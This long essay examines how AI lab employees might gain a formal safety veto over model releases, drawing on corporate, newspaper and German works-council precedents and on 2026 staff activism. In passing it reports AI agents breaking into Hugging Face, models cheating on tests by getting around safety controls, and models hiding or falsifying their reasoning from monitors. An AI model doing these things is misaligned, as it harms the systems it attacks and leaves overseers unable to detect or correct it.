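By late January 2026, six of the eight members of Ben & Jerry's board had left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). New nine-year term limits, which counted years already served, had removed three, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The two remaining members had links to Magnum and Unilever. Magnum says the departing directors had become "ineligible", according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026). In March, Mittal sued Unilever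 for defamation. She alleges that the company threatened to say publicly that she was leaving over financial misconduct unless she resigned voluntarily, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026).

On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever and part of an eighth, according to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) explains that neither the independent directors nor the foundation had the right to sue on the company's behalf. Claims about payments and the make-up of the board can continue, mainly against Magnum. Co-founder Ben Cohen is campaigning for Magnum to sell the brand, according to Fortune's *They ain’t got no soul* (2026).

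Fried's complaint that these directors were hard to remove now looks out of date, because an owner found a way to remove them. The courts may still decide that the owner broke the agreement. The ruling also exposes a weakness that any contractual safety veto could share. If only the company can sue to enforce a contract that protects a safety committee, the committee depends on managers to enforce a promise against themselves or their owner.

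### Independent directors at The Times

In 1981 the British government allowed Rupert Murdoch to buy The Times and The Sunday Times without a full competition inquiry, on the conditions that independent directors approve the appointment or dismissal of an editor and that editors control the papers' opinions and news coverage. Breaking these conditions could be a criminal offence, so they were formally stronger than any of the protections at Ben & Jerry's.

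The independent directors at The Times did little for Harold Evans, the first editor Murdoch appointed there. Evans resigned under pressure from Murdoch in March 1982, about a year after starting. The directors could have blocked a dismissal, but a resignation didn't need their approval. They also had no practical way to help an editor work for an owner who controlled the budget and wanted him gone. A head of safety at an AI developer who is protected against dismissal could face the same problem.

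The directors had more effect three decades later. After James Harding resigned as editor of The Times in December 2012, Murdoch's company chose new editors for both papers. The directors, apparently worried that the company planned to merge the titles, would not confirm them at first. The two men ran the papers anyway, as "acting" editors, until the directors approved them in September 2013. An AI developer could similarly release a model as a "preview" while a safety committee was still considering it.

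In 2019 the government relaxed the conditions so that the two papers could share more staff. An outside enforcer can make a promise harder to break, but it can also agree to end it, as the government did in 2022 when it released the company from all the conditions at the company's request.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders tried to win legal independence after they had sold their company. When Google bought the London AI developer in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. The founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly because they didn't think one corporation should control very powerful AI. In 2021 DeepMind's leaders told staff that the talks had ended without an agreement. Google owned the company and had covered its large losses, partly by waiving about £1.1 billion of its debt, so it had little reason to give up control.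 The founders would have had more bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse Google's money. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group in 2023.

### The journalists at Le Monde

Journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde first gained power in 1951, after its founding editor, Hubert Beuve-Méry, resigned over a dispute with his partners. Journalists and readers campaigned for his return, much as OpenAI's employees did for Altman. But the journalists also gained a permanent legal right to block major changes, because the settlement gave their newly formed society just over 28% of the shares. The society later increased its stake and could veto the choice of the paper's head.

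The journalists kept this power until 2010, when Le Monde had heavy debts and urgently needed new capital. They voted by a large majority to accept an offer of about €110 million from three investors, Pierre Bergé, Xavier Niel and Matthieu Pigasse, although it meant giving up control. Nobody had violated their legal rights, and they still had a veto, but using it against every investor might have closed the paper. An AI developer's staff could face a similar choice if the company couldn't pay for more computing power.

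The journalists kept a smaller stake through a group that also included other employees and readers. In 2018 Pigasse sold 49% of his holding company's interest in Le Monde to Daniel Křetínský, a Czech energy billionaire. The journalists learned of the sale only afterwards and worried that Křetínský might eventually take control of the paper.

The following September, hundreds of the newspaper's journalists signed a public appeal for a right to approve any new controlling shareholder. Niel and Pigasse agreed to give that right to the group. It applies only when control is about to change hands and doesn't let journalists overrule the current owners. The owners had no legal duty to agree, but probably did so because a public fight with most of the newsroom would have damaged their newspaper.

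## What have AI researchers won without a formal vote?

Since 2018, AI researchers have put the same kind of public pressure on their employers as Le Monde's journalists did. It has worked best on contracts, political donations and companies' positions on new laws. Staff doubts may also have made executives more cautious about releasing models in 2026, but there is no public evidence that staff pressure stopped a release.

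### Google leaves Project Maven and later drops its limits

In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. When word spread inside the company in early 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About 4,000 employees eventually signed, roughly one in twenty, and about a dozen people resigned.

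That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Days later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas. In October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications.

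The staff had changed a business decision, but one that cost Google fairly little. Managers told employees that Maven was worth about $9 million, although leaked emails showed that some executives hoped it would later bring in much more. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

The new limits were only company policy, so Google could rewrite them. In February 2025 it removed the promises on weapons and surveillance, less than seven years after making them. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI. By then Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying they had disrupted their colleagues' work.

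### Why executives listen to people they could dismiss

The best AI researchers are scarce, and rivals will hire them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for the most sought-after researchers drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep these researchers. Developers also let researchers speak unusually freely on social media, so an internal disagreement can quickly reach customers, politicians and possible recruits.

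A threat to leave is more powerful when many people make it together, because colleagues can cover for one engineer who resigns but not for half a team. OpenAI's staff made such a joint threat in November 2023.

A rough calculation helps explain which demands succeed. Suppose that refusing a demand makes each of 100 important researchers 10 percentage points more likely to leave, and that each departure would cost the company $40 million in lost progress and recruitment. With these invented numbers, the expected cost of refusing is $400 million. Executives who cared only about money would agree to drop an unpopular political position worth little to the company, but would refuse to delay a launch if the delay would cost $1 billion.

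Executives also care about safety and their reputations, so real decisions don't follow this pattern exactly. Still, staff will probably find a release much harder to stop than a donation.

### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. It is a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The group had said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, would give it $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026. They made the first donation but dropped the second, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

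Brockman had described the gift as personal, but some OpenAI employees said they saw it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that employees' own political donations were closer to Anthropic's politics than to their leaders'.

On June 1, 2026, OpenAI tried to distance itself from the group. Its post *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that the company had given nothing to any super PAC and that no outside political group represented its views. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon had previewed the post for employees, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026).

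Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more. The public learned of this only when The New York Times reported it on September 30.

Brockman's message is good evidence that employees influenced the decision, since he mentioned the effect on them himself, but they may not have been the only reason. In May he had said that he disagreed with some of the super PAC's spending, and by June the group still had not received the money it had expected by the end of March. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI.

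Brockman's decision to withhold $25 million from Leading the Future changed one executive's political spending and had no direct effect on any model. It also cost OpenAI nothing, because the money was his own. Leading the Future still had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. But the employees achieved more by discouraging the gift than they could have by making rival donations. In July, a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, less than 1% of what Brockman withheld.

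### OpenAI changes its mind about state laws

In April 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for AI catastrophes. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Fortune (2026) that it offered "near total protection from liability" in return for a very weak requirement. OpenAI replied that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

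By September the company's position looked quite different. It had backed another Illinois bill, SB 315, which Curi describes as a transparency measure. In August it had asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's main AI safety law, which OpenAI had originally opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

On September 9, OpenAI's head of global affairs endorsed four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). According to Lehane, two would set standards for AI auditors and create a way to approve independent safety assessors. The others covered chatbots used by children and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills.

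Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped push OpenAI towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI attributes the change to its models becoming much more capable, which a spokesperson told Curi "ultimately drives our policy positions". The timing fits both accounts, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which alarmed both employees and executives. Curi adds that companies had begun to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Employees probably helped change OpenAI's position, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

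OpenAI also endorsed the four bills late, after California's legislature had passed them, so its support could only help persuade the governor to sign. None of this stopped a release, but a law requiring independent assessments could affect many later releases, and OpenAI couldn't repeal it the way Google dropped its principles.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) stresses in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers did not ask any company to slow down at that point. By September, the statement had more than 1,300 signers.

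Support varied widely between companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes an early count of 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind unit. These were about 10%, 3% and 2% of employees, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. The shares among technical staff were probably higher, because LinkedIn also counts sales, legal and other staff.

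Many of the signers held leadership positions, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement. An engineer took little risk by signing something that the chief executive had also signed. The statement is therefore better evidence of a shared worry than of staff forcing their employers to act.

Its cautious wording helped attract so many signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that it understated the danger. Mowshowitz thought it went about as far as it could without losing important signers. Both may be right, and staff who want a large coalition will usually have to ask for less.

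The statement did give OpenAI and Anthropic a public position to live up to. In September Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and said OpenAI would accept slower progress in its models' capabilities as a result. But the signers hadn't asked anyone to withhold a model, and the break-ins were a more obvious cause of that summer's training pauses.

### Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic

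In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

Two colleagues still at Anthropic supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent AI. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Anthropic had largely avoided this kind of public criticism from its own researchers until then (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

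Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees had to stay for six before they owned any outright, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). This made it hard to dismiss his warning as a way of raising Anthropic's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

However, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He worried that competition would lead it to do so later. He wasn't objecting to a particular launch, so Anthropic had no release decision to reverse.

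His resignation had a clearer effect on politics. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. No public change in Anthropic's policy directly resulted from the resignation. Amodei, the chief executive, had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier, so it would be hard to distinguish the effect of staff pressure from that of his existing beliefs.

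### The argument over unreleased models

The disagreement concerned release decisions most directly on November 24, when Mills reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would find a fix, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

The employees had technical reasons for their doubts. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models have become better at cheating on them, sometimes by getting around safety controls. Researchers used to catch dangerous behaviour by reading the reasoning a model wrote before acting, but sources told Mills that the most advanced models now sometimes omit this reasoning or write a misleading version.

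OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Six days after Mills's story, Amodei announced Anthropic's release pause and pretraining delay. This looks more like a staff victory over a release than any other event in 2026.

It probably wasn't a simple win. Anthropic had already mentioned a pretraining delay in its reply to Mills, so the article can't have caused the delay, though months of internal argument might have. The release pause also addressed a somewhat different problem. Anthropic was waiting for better misuse filters, meant to stop customers from using a model to do harm, whereas the employees were mostly worried that nobody could control the model itself.

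Stopping a release might not give these employees what they want. Under one proposal, developers would keep their best models to themselves and sell only products and services based on them. The company would then have exclusive use of a system that its own staff consider unsafe. An unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

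### OpenAI dismisses three safety staff

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

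OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. On October 9, after the three published a letter to its leadership, the company repeated that it had acted "after a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reported that the company also denied the dismissals were retaliation.

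The three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but would not put that in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT department had not acted when she asked it to remove it.

In their letter, the three denied leaking the concerns reported in the press a month earlier about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to end METR's work or give outside auditors much less access. They also warned that colleagues had become afraid to speak up.

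OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control information, because details of its models' weaknesses could help attackers. But without the evidence, outsiders and perhaps employees can't tell whether it enforced a reasonable rule or punished people who were too open with an auditor. Employees who are unsure which conversations with METR are allowed may have fewer of them, even if OpenAI never intended that.

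Whistleblower law may protect some staff in this position, but it doesn't restore their influence over a model during a dispute. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building, which presumably ended his access to the investigation immediately. If he had held a formal veto, the company would at least have had to explain why the post was empty.

The episode also suggests that scarcity doesn't protect everyone equally. A developer will notice almost immediately if it loses the people who train its next model, but it may not notice the loss of people who look for problems until something goes wrong, and in the meantime it may face fewer objections. The employees with the best evidence of danger may therefore have less bargaining power than colleagues who know less about it.

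### Trying to unionise Google DeepMind

A union could make it harder for a company to single out individual employees. In May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its work for military organisations. In April 2025, after Google dropped its promise on weapons, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. Some of them objected to Google's contracts with the Israeli government, and several employees had resigned.

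British law would give a recognised union only part of what these employees wanted. If a union wins recognition through the statutory procedure, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays. It can agree to discuss military contracts and model releases, but it doesn't have to. A lawful strike must be mainly about matters such as working conditions, duties or dismissals. Staff could perhaps strike lawfully over being ordered to do weapons work, but it would be harder to do so over Google's choice of customers.

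In a dispute like OpenAI's, a union could represent a dismissed tester, demand to see the evidence and organise colleagues who would be afraid to act alone. This would make it safer for staff to object to a release, but it would not give them a right to block it.

### What happens when AI does more of the research

Executives listen to researchers largely because they need them, and AI is taking over some of the researchers' work. In June 2026 Anthropic published research arguing that its Claude models already wrote most of the code it added to its codebase, according to Nolan's report on the July statement. Lehane wrote in September that AI agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. OpenAI wants to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision.

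In the earlier example, each departure cost the company $40 million, and refusing a staff demand had an expected cost of $400 million. If AI agents could do enough of a researcher's work to reduce the cost of a departure to $10 million, the expected cost of refusing would fall to $100 million. The company would then have less reason to give way, even if its staff were just as worried and willing to leave.

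Partial automation could have the opposite effect for a while. If ten researchers direct AI agents that do the work of a thousand people, losing two of the ten might be very disruptive. Ten people can also agree on a demand more easily than a thousand. But management can choose ten people more carefully, and would probably prefer researchers who are unlikely to cause trouble.

Safety work may be among the last to lose its value. If the most capable models can hide their reasoning, as Mills's sources say, a developer would be unwise to rely on similar models to check them. People who can design a test and recognise a suspicious result would then stay hard to replace. How much influence they would have depends on whether executives want the results.

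Speaking out in public depends less on being irreplaceable. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and the company could presumably have managed without him, but he reached more than 100 million people. But former employees will have less to tell the public if AI agents run most of the experiments and few people see the results.

Staff will probably lose bargaining power as automation advances, although they may gain some first. Lehane said in September that AI systems were not yet improving themselves without human direction, so researchers still have some bargaining power. Those who want a formal right over releases have good reason to ask for it soon.

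### What happens when staff can sell their shares

Anthropic's listing in November let many employees sell their shares. OpenAI's planned listing has slipped towards 2027, so its staff may have to wait longer.

Cash makes a threat to leave more believable. If it meant that a refusal raised each of the 100 researchers' chance of leaving by 25 percentage points instead of 10, the expected cost of refusing would rise from $100 million to $250 million, even at the lower cost per departure. This would restore some, but not all, of the power lost to automation.

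Rich employees can also act outside the company. The OpenAI group that pooled $200,000 was tiny compared with Leading the Future, but a few dozen people who had sold shares in a successful listing could match Brockman's $25 million. They might find it easier to influence a law than their employer's next launch.

Wealth can also weaken a researcher's threat to quit. Executives have a reason to concede only if it will persuade people to stay, and someone rich enough to retire may leave anyway.

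## What do works councils and employee directors show?

German law gives employees a say in how their company works, even if they are easy to replace. They can elect a works council, whose consent the employer needs for certain decisions, and in larger companies they also elect some of the directors. These arrangements, known as codetermination, have lasted for decades, but they give employees little control over what a company sells.

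### How German employees won these rights

A chronology by the Hans Böckler Foundation starts with a 1916 German law that created workers' committees in establishments vital to the war effort. Employers had to consult the committees but could ignore their advice. In November 1918, when Germany had been defeated and a workers' revolution seemed possible, employers agreed with the unions to allow works councils in firms with 50 or more employees. The Works Council Act of 1920 required them in firms with 20 or more.

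Many workers thought Germany's 1920 works council law was far too weak, and 100,000 people protested against it outside parliament (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022, *Codetermination and Power in the Workplace*). Judges and employers weakened the councils further over the next decade, and the Nazis abolished them in 1934.

The Allied Control Council's *Law № 22 Works Councils* (1946) permitted elected councils again. Two years later the Allied occupiers gave workers half the board seats at large iron, coal and steel companies, whose owners had helped to finance the Nazis. In 1951 West Germany's parliament passed its own law requiring equal representation at mining, coal and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees.

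The unions wanted equal representation everywhere, but by 1952 employers had regained much of their strength. A law passed that year gave workers only a third of the board seats in other industries and reduced the councils' powers. A 1972 reform strengthened the councils again. In 1976 parliament gave workers half the seats at companies with more than 2,000 employees, but let the shareholders' side break ties.

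German workers made their largest gains when employers were weak or discredited, which supports the idea that AI researchers should ask for formal rights while their employers still need their work. The German workers also got their rights written into statutes. If they had accepted a promise in each company's policy instead, employers could have withdrawn it as soon as they recovered.

### Decisions that need the council's consent

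Employees in Germany can elect a works council in any establishment with at least five staff, and councils cover about 40% of the country's workers, according to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026). Under the Works Constitution Act (English translation, Federal Ministry of Justice), the decisions that need a council's consent include working hours, overtime, leave, bonus rates, health protection at work, and technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

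Suppose an AI developer wants to install software in its Munich office that records how much work each engineer does, and the works council refuses. Either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee with, say, three people from each side and an independent chair. If the two sides can't agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The chair doesn't vote in the first round. If that vote is tied, the committee discusses the matter again and holds a second vote, in which the chair takes part.

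The committee's decision replaces the agreement that the two sides failed to reach. Neither side can block a decision by staying away, because the remaining members can still decide. The employer pays the committee's costs.

An outsider can overrule the council's refusal, but management can't choose that outsider alone. This makes the council's right much stronger than a veto the chief executive can set aside.

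The council has a weaker right over hiring and transfers. It can refuse consent only for reasons listed in the Act, and if it doesn't reply within a week, the law treats its silence as consent. An employer with an urgent need can go ahead temporarily, but if the council disputes the urgency, the employer must go to court within three days. An employer who defies a final court order to reverse the decision faces a fine of up to €250 a day, a negligible amount for a large AI developer.

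At an AI developer, the rules would work roughly like this:

| Decision | What the council gets | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Software that tracks engineers' performance | Consent | Conciliation committee |
| Overtime to finish a model on time | Consent | Conciliation committee |
| Moving a safety tester to another team | Consent, which it can refuse only on listed grounds | Labour court |
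| Dismissing a safety tester | Consultation beforehand | Labour court, if the tester sues |
| Using AI in employees' own work | Information and consultation | Management |
| Releasing a model to customers | At most, information about the plans | Management |

The overtime rule could occasionally delay a launch, though the conciliation committee might well approve the extra hours. The monitoring rule could even hinder safety, because a developer that wanted to log how its staff used a dangerous internal model would probably need the council's consent.

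### Protection for council members

An employer may not obstruct council members' work or let that work harm their careers. A separate law rules out most ordinary dismissals during a member's term and for a year afterwards. To dismiss a member immediately for serious misconduct, the employer needs consent from the rest of the council or, if they refuse, from a labour court. Similar rules stop an employer from removing members by transferring them to another site.

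Other employees get less protection, but the employer must still give the council its reasons before dismissing anyone, or the dismissal is void. If the three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had worked under German rules with a works council, the company would have had to give its reasons to their elected colleagues first. The council could not have vetoed the dismissals, but in some cases its objection can keep an employee in the job until a court decides.

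Council members also accept restrictions. The council can't call a strike or interfere with management on its own initiative, and its members must keep business secrets that the employer has declared confidential. A member who learned of an alarming test result might therefore be unable to tell the public.

### ChatGPT in Hamburg

German law gives employees much less say over products. In companies with more than 100 permanent employees, the works council appoints a finance committee, which the employer must inform about production, investment and marketing. The committee can discuss these plans but can't reject them, and the employer may withhold information if sharing it would put business secrets at risk. At an AI developer, that could include details of a model's weaknesses.

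A company and its council can agree to more than the law requires, but either side can normally end such an agreement with three months' notice. Its terms continue after that only on subjects where the conciliation committee could impose a decision. Model releases aren't one of those subjects, so a voluntary agreement on them would probably lapse after the notice period.

Employers must also consult the council about plans to use AI in employees' work. A case in Hamburg in January 2024 showed how little consultation can achieve. The employer, a global maker of medical technology according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), let staff use ChatGPT and similar tools through private accounts, at their own expense, and published guidelines for doing so. The group works council asked the labour court to order the company to block ChatGPT.

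The court refused, according to *Germany: Does the Works Council Have a Say When Employees Use ChatGPT?* by Schulke and Papke, who appear to have worked on the case as lawyers. It held that the guidelines only covered how people did their work, which doesn't require the council's consent. The employer couldn't see into private accounts, so ChatGPT wasn't a monitoring device, and an existing agreement already covered browser records. The court saw no concrete danger to health. The council had a right to be consulted about AI, but a breach of that right would not have justified an order to block the software.

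The result might have been different if the company had provided the accounts, because it could then have monitored what people typed. This was also an early decision by a lower court, and other courts need not follow it. Still, the council couldn't keep an AI product out of its members' workplace, and it would have had an even weaker case for stopping a company from selling one to the public.

### Employee directors

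A large German company has two boards. The executive board runs the business. The supervisory board appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives, and it approves some major decisions, such as very large investments. Employees elect members only to the supervisory board.

According to *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019), employees elect a third of the board at companies with 501 to 2,000 employees and half at larger ones. Under the 1976 law, the chair, who is usually a shareholder representative, can break a tie. The 1951 law for mining, coal and steel instead adds a neutral member, whom both sides normally have to accept.

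Suppose a developer's rules send a risky release to its supervisory board, where the ten employee directors want to wait and the ten shareholder directors want to launch. Under the 1976 law, the board votes again, and if it ties again, the chair gets an extra vote and the launch goes ahead. Under the 1951 law, the neutral member would break the tie, so the employee directors could win even against a united shareholder side.

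Formal votes seldom matter much, because boards try to reach a consensus and employee directors often defer to the others on strategy. One French employee director, first elected in 1999, said in an interview that they had never overturned a vote. In a Finnish survey that Jäger, Noy and Schoefer cite, fewer than 5% of employee representatives said they had influence over strategy, production, outsourcing or investment. A Finnish representative complained that managers had usually made up their minds before the board heard about a plan.

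Employee directors have more influence over working conditions, and they tell the rest of the board things it wouldn't otherwise hear. The French director said shareholder representatives "live in their bubble" and were often surprised by facts that workers found basic. An AI developer's directors could similarly learn a lot from someone who had tested the model. If the other directors cared about the danger, such a person might have real authority over a launch even without the votes to stop it.

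### What happened to companies with employee directors

Economists have long worried that employee directors would harm a company. Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979 that workers would use their power to start "eating it up", until investors stopped providing capital. A 1994 change in German law gave Jäger, Schoefer and Heining a good way to test this prediction.

Until August 1994, almost all German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board, however small the company was. Parliament then ended the requirement for new corporations with no more than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. The economists compared corporations founded in the two years before the change with those founded in the two years after. They also checked the results against limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, in case older and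 younger companies differed for other reasons.

Companies with employee directors paid wages 0.4% to 2.3% higher, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The main estimates ruled out an increase of more than about 4%. These companies also produced 2% to 8% more value per worker and, if anything, invested more. Founders did not generally delay incorporation until the requirement ended, which suggests that they didn't think it very costly.

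Finland introduced a right to employee representation in 1991 for firms with at least 150 employees. Jäger, Schoefer and Jarkko Harju compared firms that had 150 to 250 employees before the reform with firms that had 50 to 149. Wages rose slightly in the firms covered by the new right, and labour productivity rose by more. Finnish firms and workers can negotiate the form of representation, and they often choose information-sharing over formal power.

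Managers don't seem to mind these arrangements much. In Swedish surveys, 61% of directors thought employee representation on boards helped their companies and only 9% thought it did harm. Jäger and Schoefer also describe a comparison of ten major reforms across 14 European countries, which found no significant effect on wages, productivity or economic growth. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects in either direction.

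These studies are fairly good evidence that a minority of employee directors won't ruin a company, but much weaker evidence about a safety veto. None of them measured whether employees prevented a dangerous product from going on sale. The German companies were also mostly small, and their employee directors could always be outvoted. Jäger and Schoefer suggest that the effects are small partly because the laws give workers so little power. A binding veto would give them more, so its benefits and drawbacks could both be larger.

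There is less evidence about stronger rights. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining mention a 1981 study by Jan Svejnar, which found that equal representation in coal and steel had raised wages by about 6%. The study used industry-wide average wages, so something else may have caused the rise. If the estimate is right, employees with more power used some of it to get better pay, which may be a reason to keep a safety veto separate from pay bargaining.

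### Legal obstacles in the United States

US law makes it risky for a company to set up its own works council. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces federal labor law in most private companies, explains in *Interfering with or dominating a union (Section 8(a)(2))* that an employer may not "dominate or interfere with" a labor organization or support it financially. Congress wanted to stop employers from creating fake unions to keep out real ones, but the ban covers any employee committee that deals with management about grievances, pay, hours or working conditions, even if nobody calls it a union.

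The best-known case involved Electromation, an Indiana company that made electrical parts. After employees complained about changes to pay and attendance rules in 1989, the company set up "action committees" of employees and managers to discuss such problems. The NLRB ruled in 1992 that the committees were unlawful, and a federal appeals court agreed two years later. According to the Louisiana Law Blog, the board said that an employer dominates an organization if management creates it, largely determines its structure and function, and can end it by "fiat".

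That would describe most internal safety committees at AI developers. However, the ban applies only to committees that deal with management about employment matters, so a panel that discusses only model risk may fall outside it. Venable (1995) describes a hospital nurses' committee that discussed professional practice and training. A federal appeals court ruled that the committee was not a labor organization because it didn't exist mainly to deal with management over employment. A safety panel would be in a similar position until it started negotiating over testers' workloads or protection from discipline.

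Employees could avoid the ban by creating and running an independent council. But the company might then be unable to fund it, whereas German employers have to pay their councils' costs.

Giving staff a real veto creates a different problem, because they could lose their federal right to unionise. That right does not cover "managerial" employees, who make or effectively control company policy. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that professors at Yeshiva University were managerial because they largely decided what the university taught, how it graded students and whom it admitted. Testers who could block a release might be managerial for the same reason. Their committee would then probably not be a labor organization, so the company could lawfully create and fund it, but the testers could lose the law's protection against dismissal for organising a union.

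A recognised union wouldn't have much say over releases either. US employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, though they don't have to agree to what the union asks. They usually don't have to bargain over which products to sell. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that a cleaning company did not have to bargain over its decision to drop a customer, even though it had dismissed the workers assigned to that customer. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer quote the ruling on an employer's need for "unencumbered decision-making". The company did have to bargain over the effects on its workers. A union at an AI developer could similarly demand talks about the long hours before a launch, but not about whether to launch.

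Company law is more flexible, because a US company can give its staff a special class of shares with the right to elect directors. Anthropic's employee shares don't go that far. Employees reportedly vote on one director, and only if a board committee refuses the trust's decision about that seat. In 2018, Democratic senators proposed two bills that would have let employees elect between a third and 40% of the directors at large companies. Neither became law, and both would still have let shareholders outvote employees.

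### Proposals for AI developers

*Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist for Brookings in early 2025, suggests that technical staff at AI developers could press for an elected representative on the board and for works councils that would advise executives. It argues that these staff are scarce enough to have the bargaining power to get both. The article acknowledges that there may be no single employee who can stop a release. The proposals wouldn't change that, since an advisory council can't block a launch and one director can't outvote the rest.

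A director elected by employees could still have helped OpenAI's board in November 2023, when it badly misjudged how staff would react to Sam Altman's dismissal. That director might have warned the others or persuaded them to explain their decision. But the same director might also have voted to keep Altman, and staff representatives won't necessarily put safety first.

Others want AI workers to unionise. An article in IPS Journal reports that Google DeepMind's British staff decided to do so in 2026. It argues that US workers could too, and points to the Hollywood writers and actors who used strikes and bargaining to limit how studios used AI. The comparison is imperfect, because the writers and actors were protecting their own scripts, voices and likenesses, while a union that wanted to block a model for the public's sake would be making a demand less closely tied to its members' jobs.

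The article also describes obstacles in the US, where employers can delay recognising a union for months or years and face very weak penalties for illegally dismissing organisers. Only about 1.3% of workers in professional and technical services belong to a union. An organising drive that began when staff first became worried about a model would probably finish long after the model was released.

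A more basic objection is that employees may not want to be more careful than their managers. One commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, had talked to staff at major AI developers and thought they worried less about safety than management did. Another pointed out that unions serve their members, so an AI union might push for faster sales, just as fossil fuel unions defend their industry.

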